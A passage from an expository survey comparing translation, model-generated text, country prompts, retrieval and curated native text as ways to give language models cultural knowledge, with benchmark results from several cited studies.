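Adding translated text may help little when a model already has a reasonable amount of native text. Yu and colleagues added 324 million tokens, mostly in African languages and translated by GPT-4.1, to the training mixture for a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's scores on four general benchmarks each changed by less than one point. They didn't test cultural knowledge.

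The method also depends on a good translation system. The 36 languages in MultiSynt/MT are all spoken in Europe or nearby, and none are indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa.

### Text that a model writes

A developer can ask a large model to write about a culture instead of translating text. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this and also searched for better web pages when building a family of multilingual models at Alibaba.

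To find the pages, they had a language model rate documents from FineWeb2 and similar crawls for quality and label each one's country and subject. They kept documents that scored above 7 and whose country matched the language. This rule presumably drops a Turkish page about Turkish life in Berlin. For some small languages, a model also rephrased the pages and wrote questions and answers about them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro divided broad cultural themes into narrower topics, which the team used to generate multiple-choice questions. The selected pages and generated questions made up about 35% of the last 500 billion training tokens.

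To test the data, Jiang and colleagues used it in 10 billion tokens of further training for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Test | Without cultural data | With cultural data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INCLUDE (exams from many countries) | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| IndoMMLU (Indonesian exams) | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| TurkishMMLU (Turkish exams) | 60.1 | 64.0 |

These gains are modest, and nobody tested the selected pages and the generated questions separately. The selected pages already contained native text, so selecting them only gave that text more weight. All three tests are multiple-choice, so training on thousands of multiple-choice questions may have helped with the format as well as the content.

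Gemini learned about Turkey from its training data, and Turkish people presumably wrote much of the relevant text. Synthetic text from Gemini can pass this knowledge to a smaller model and present each fact in the varied contexts that help models use it. It can't supply knowledge of a custom that no one described in Gemini's training data.

Synthetic text about a culture that the generating model has learned little about is likely to be fluent but contain mistakes. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) found that models were better at generating training data in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, and warns that their weaknesses pass to the models trained on their output. Developers can't easily filter out the mistakes using the model's stated confidence. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested were right only 20–50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%.

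One remedy is to have the model generate text from local sources. *UPDESH* (2025) did this with Wikipedia for 13 Indian languages, but notes that Wikipedia has little on some communities' customs and may favour well-documented urban practices.

El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of sources for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic in *NileChat*. They generated text from prompts that drew on about 2.3 million local news articles, Wikipedia, proverbs, lines from television shows, and 1,200 personas based on World Values Survey respondents. They also translated English educational pages and collected about 140,000 web articles on local food, festivals and other topics. On a scale where 1 is fully dialectal, the generated Egyptian stories and conversations averaged 0.84, compared with 0.45 for the translated pages.

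The resulting 3-billion-parameter model beat other Arabic models of similar size on tests that included cultural knowledge and values. Generating and translating the text took only about 4,400 GPU-hours, but the method used material that Egyptian and Moroccan journalists, scriptwriters and survey respondents had already produced.

### Naming the country in the prompt

Prompting costs almost nothing. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested it on eight models with the 24-question survey behind Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They ran the survey 50 times per model with no country named, and 50 times with a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) for each of six countries. They measured the gap between a model and a country as

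distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|, summed over the six dimensions.

The total distance across the six countries fell for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 1,037 to 792, or 24%. The paper gives 31% because it divides the fall by the lower figure. Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six countries.

The results also varied by country. Across all eight models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. Every model prompted to be French ended up closer to Americans than to the French. These distances depend on constants added to each dimension to centre the scale, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

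Newer models show the same unevenness. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' answers with World Values Survey answers on 101 questions, using a distance from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's answers were initially about 0.34 from the target population's. Telling it the user's country reduced the distance by only 0.007, while asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer reduced it by 0.073. Asking in the local language without naming a country slightly increased the distance for three of the four models.

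The prediction result shows that GPT-5.4 had learned more about national opinion than its ordinary answers revealed. But prompts of this kind don't add knowledge, and naming a country can encourage clichés, as when Sarvam-M described Indian food in the style of a travel brochure. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that explicit cultural context made answers more stereotypical.

### Retrieval from local documents

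Retrieval software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, which can supply facts the model never learned. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about Latin American culture. The model's score rose from 60.2% to 93.4% when it received five passages from a collection of 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles.

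The questions came from those same articles, so the test measures retrieval under ideal conditions. When Chen and colleagues gave models general web search results, GPT-5.2 and a small ByteDance model gained only 4–5 points on MSQA, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. They blame poorly indexed local sources and the models' failure to use the search results. MSQA also requires written answers, which are harder than multiple choice.

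Collections built for retrieval also have gaps. The Latin American collection has 1,306 articles on music but only 140 on crafts, and Poulenard and colleagues conclude that covering oral traditions will require sources that communities help create. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) found that web search improved scores on BLEnD and NormAd more than a ready-made cultural database did. A quarter of the entries in one of the database's sources were about the United States. But web search also made models more likely to affirm stereotypes, and human raters did not find the answers more culturally aware.

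### Comparing the alternatives

The GPU-hours for translation in the table are rough averages from Idahl and colleagues' figures. Small translation models used about 4,600 GPU-hours per language and large ones about 150,000, but in Swedish, language models trained on either kind of translation got similar benchmark scores.

| Method | Cost | Coverage gained | Main failure | Native sources needed? |
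| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Thousands of GPU-hours per language, or far more | Language skills and school knowledge | Keeps the topics of the English web | Some, to build the translation system |
| Generated text | Thousands of GPU-hours | Knowledge that a larger model already has | Spreads that model's mistakes | Yes, for anything it doesn't know |
| Prompting | Almost none | Better use of existing knowledge | Stereotypes and uneven results | No |
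| Retrieval | Longer prompts and an index to maintain | Specific facts, with a source | The collection may lack the answer | Yes, a searchable collection |
| Curated native text | Months of people's time | Local facts, idioms and arguments | Often too little text | Yes, this is the source itself |

A developer probably doesn't need newly curated text for a language such as Indonesian or Turkish, which has billions of tokens of native web text. Automatic selection can find the local pages, translation can fill gaps in science and mathematics, and a prompt can name the user's country. Large models may also contain enough information about a well-documented culture to help train smaller models.

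That approach stops working when the knowledge isn't online. Someone has to record the stories, scan the local newspaper or write down how a ceremony differs between villages before software can translate, rephrase or retrieve any of it. Speakers also have to write the tests, because translated text would have looked like a complete substitute without the Norwegian broadcaster's quiz questions and the questions that Indonesians wrote for COPAL-ID.

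The alternatives may even make small curated collections more useful. The Wikipedia articles in the Latin American test had about 51 million characters, or somewhat over 10 million tokens. That is very little for pretraining, but as a searchable collection the articles raised the score by 33 points. A community could also withdraw a document from such a collection, whereas a model trained on the document keeps what it learned. But the model has to be able to read the documents, and in a language like Ekpeye, where the best models barely follow a translated question, a model would need more training text first.
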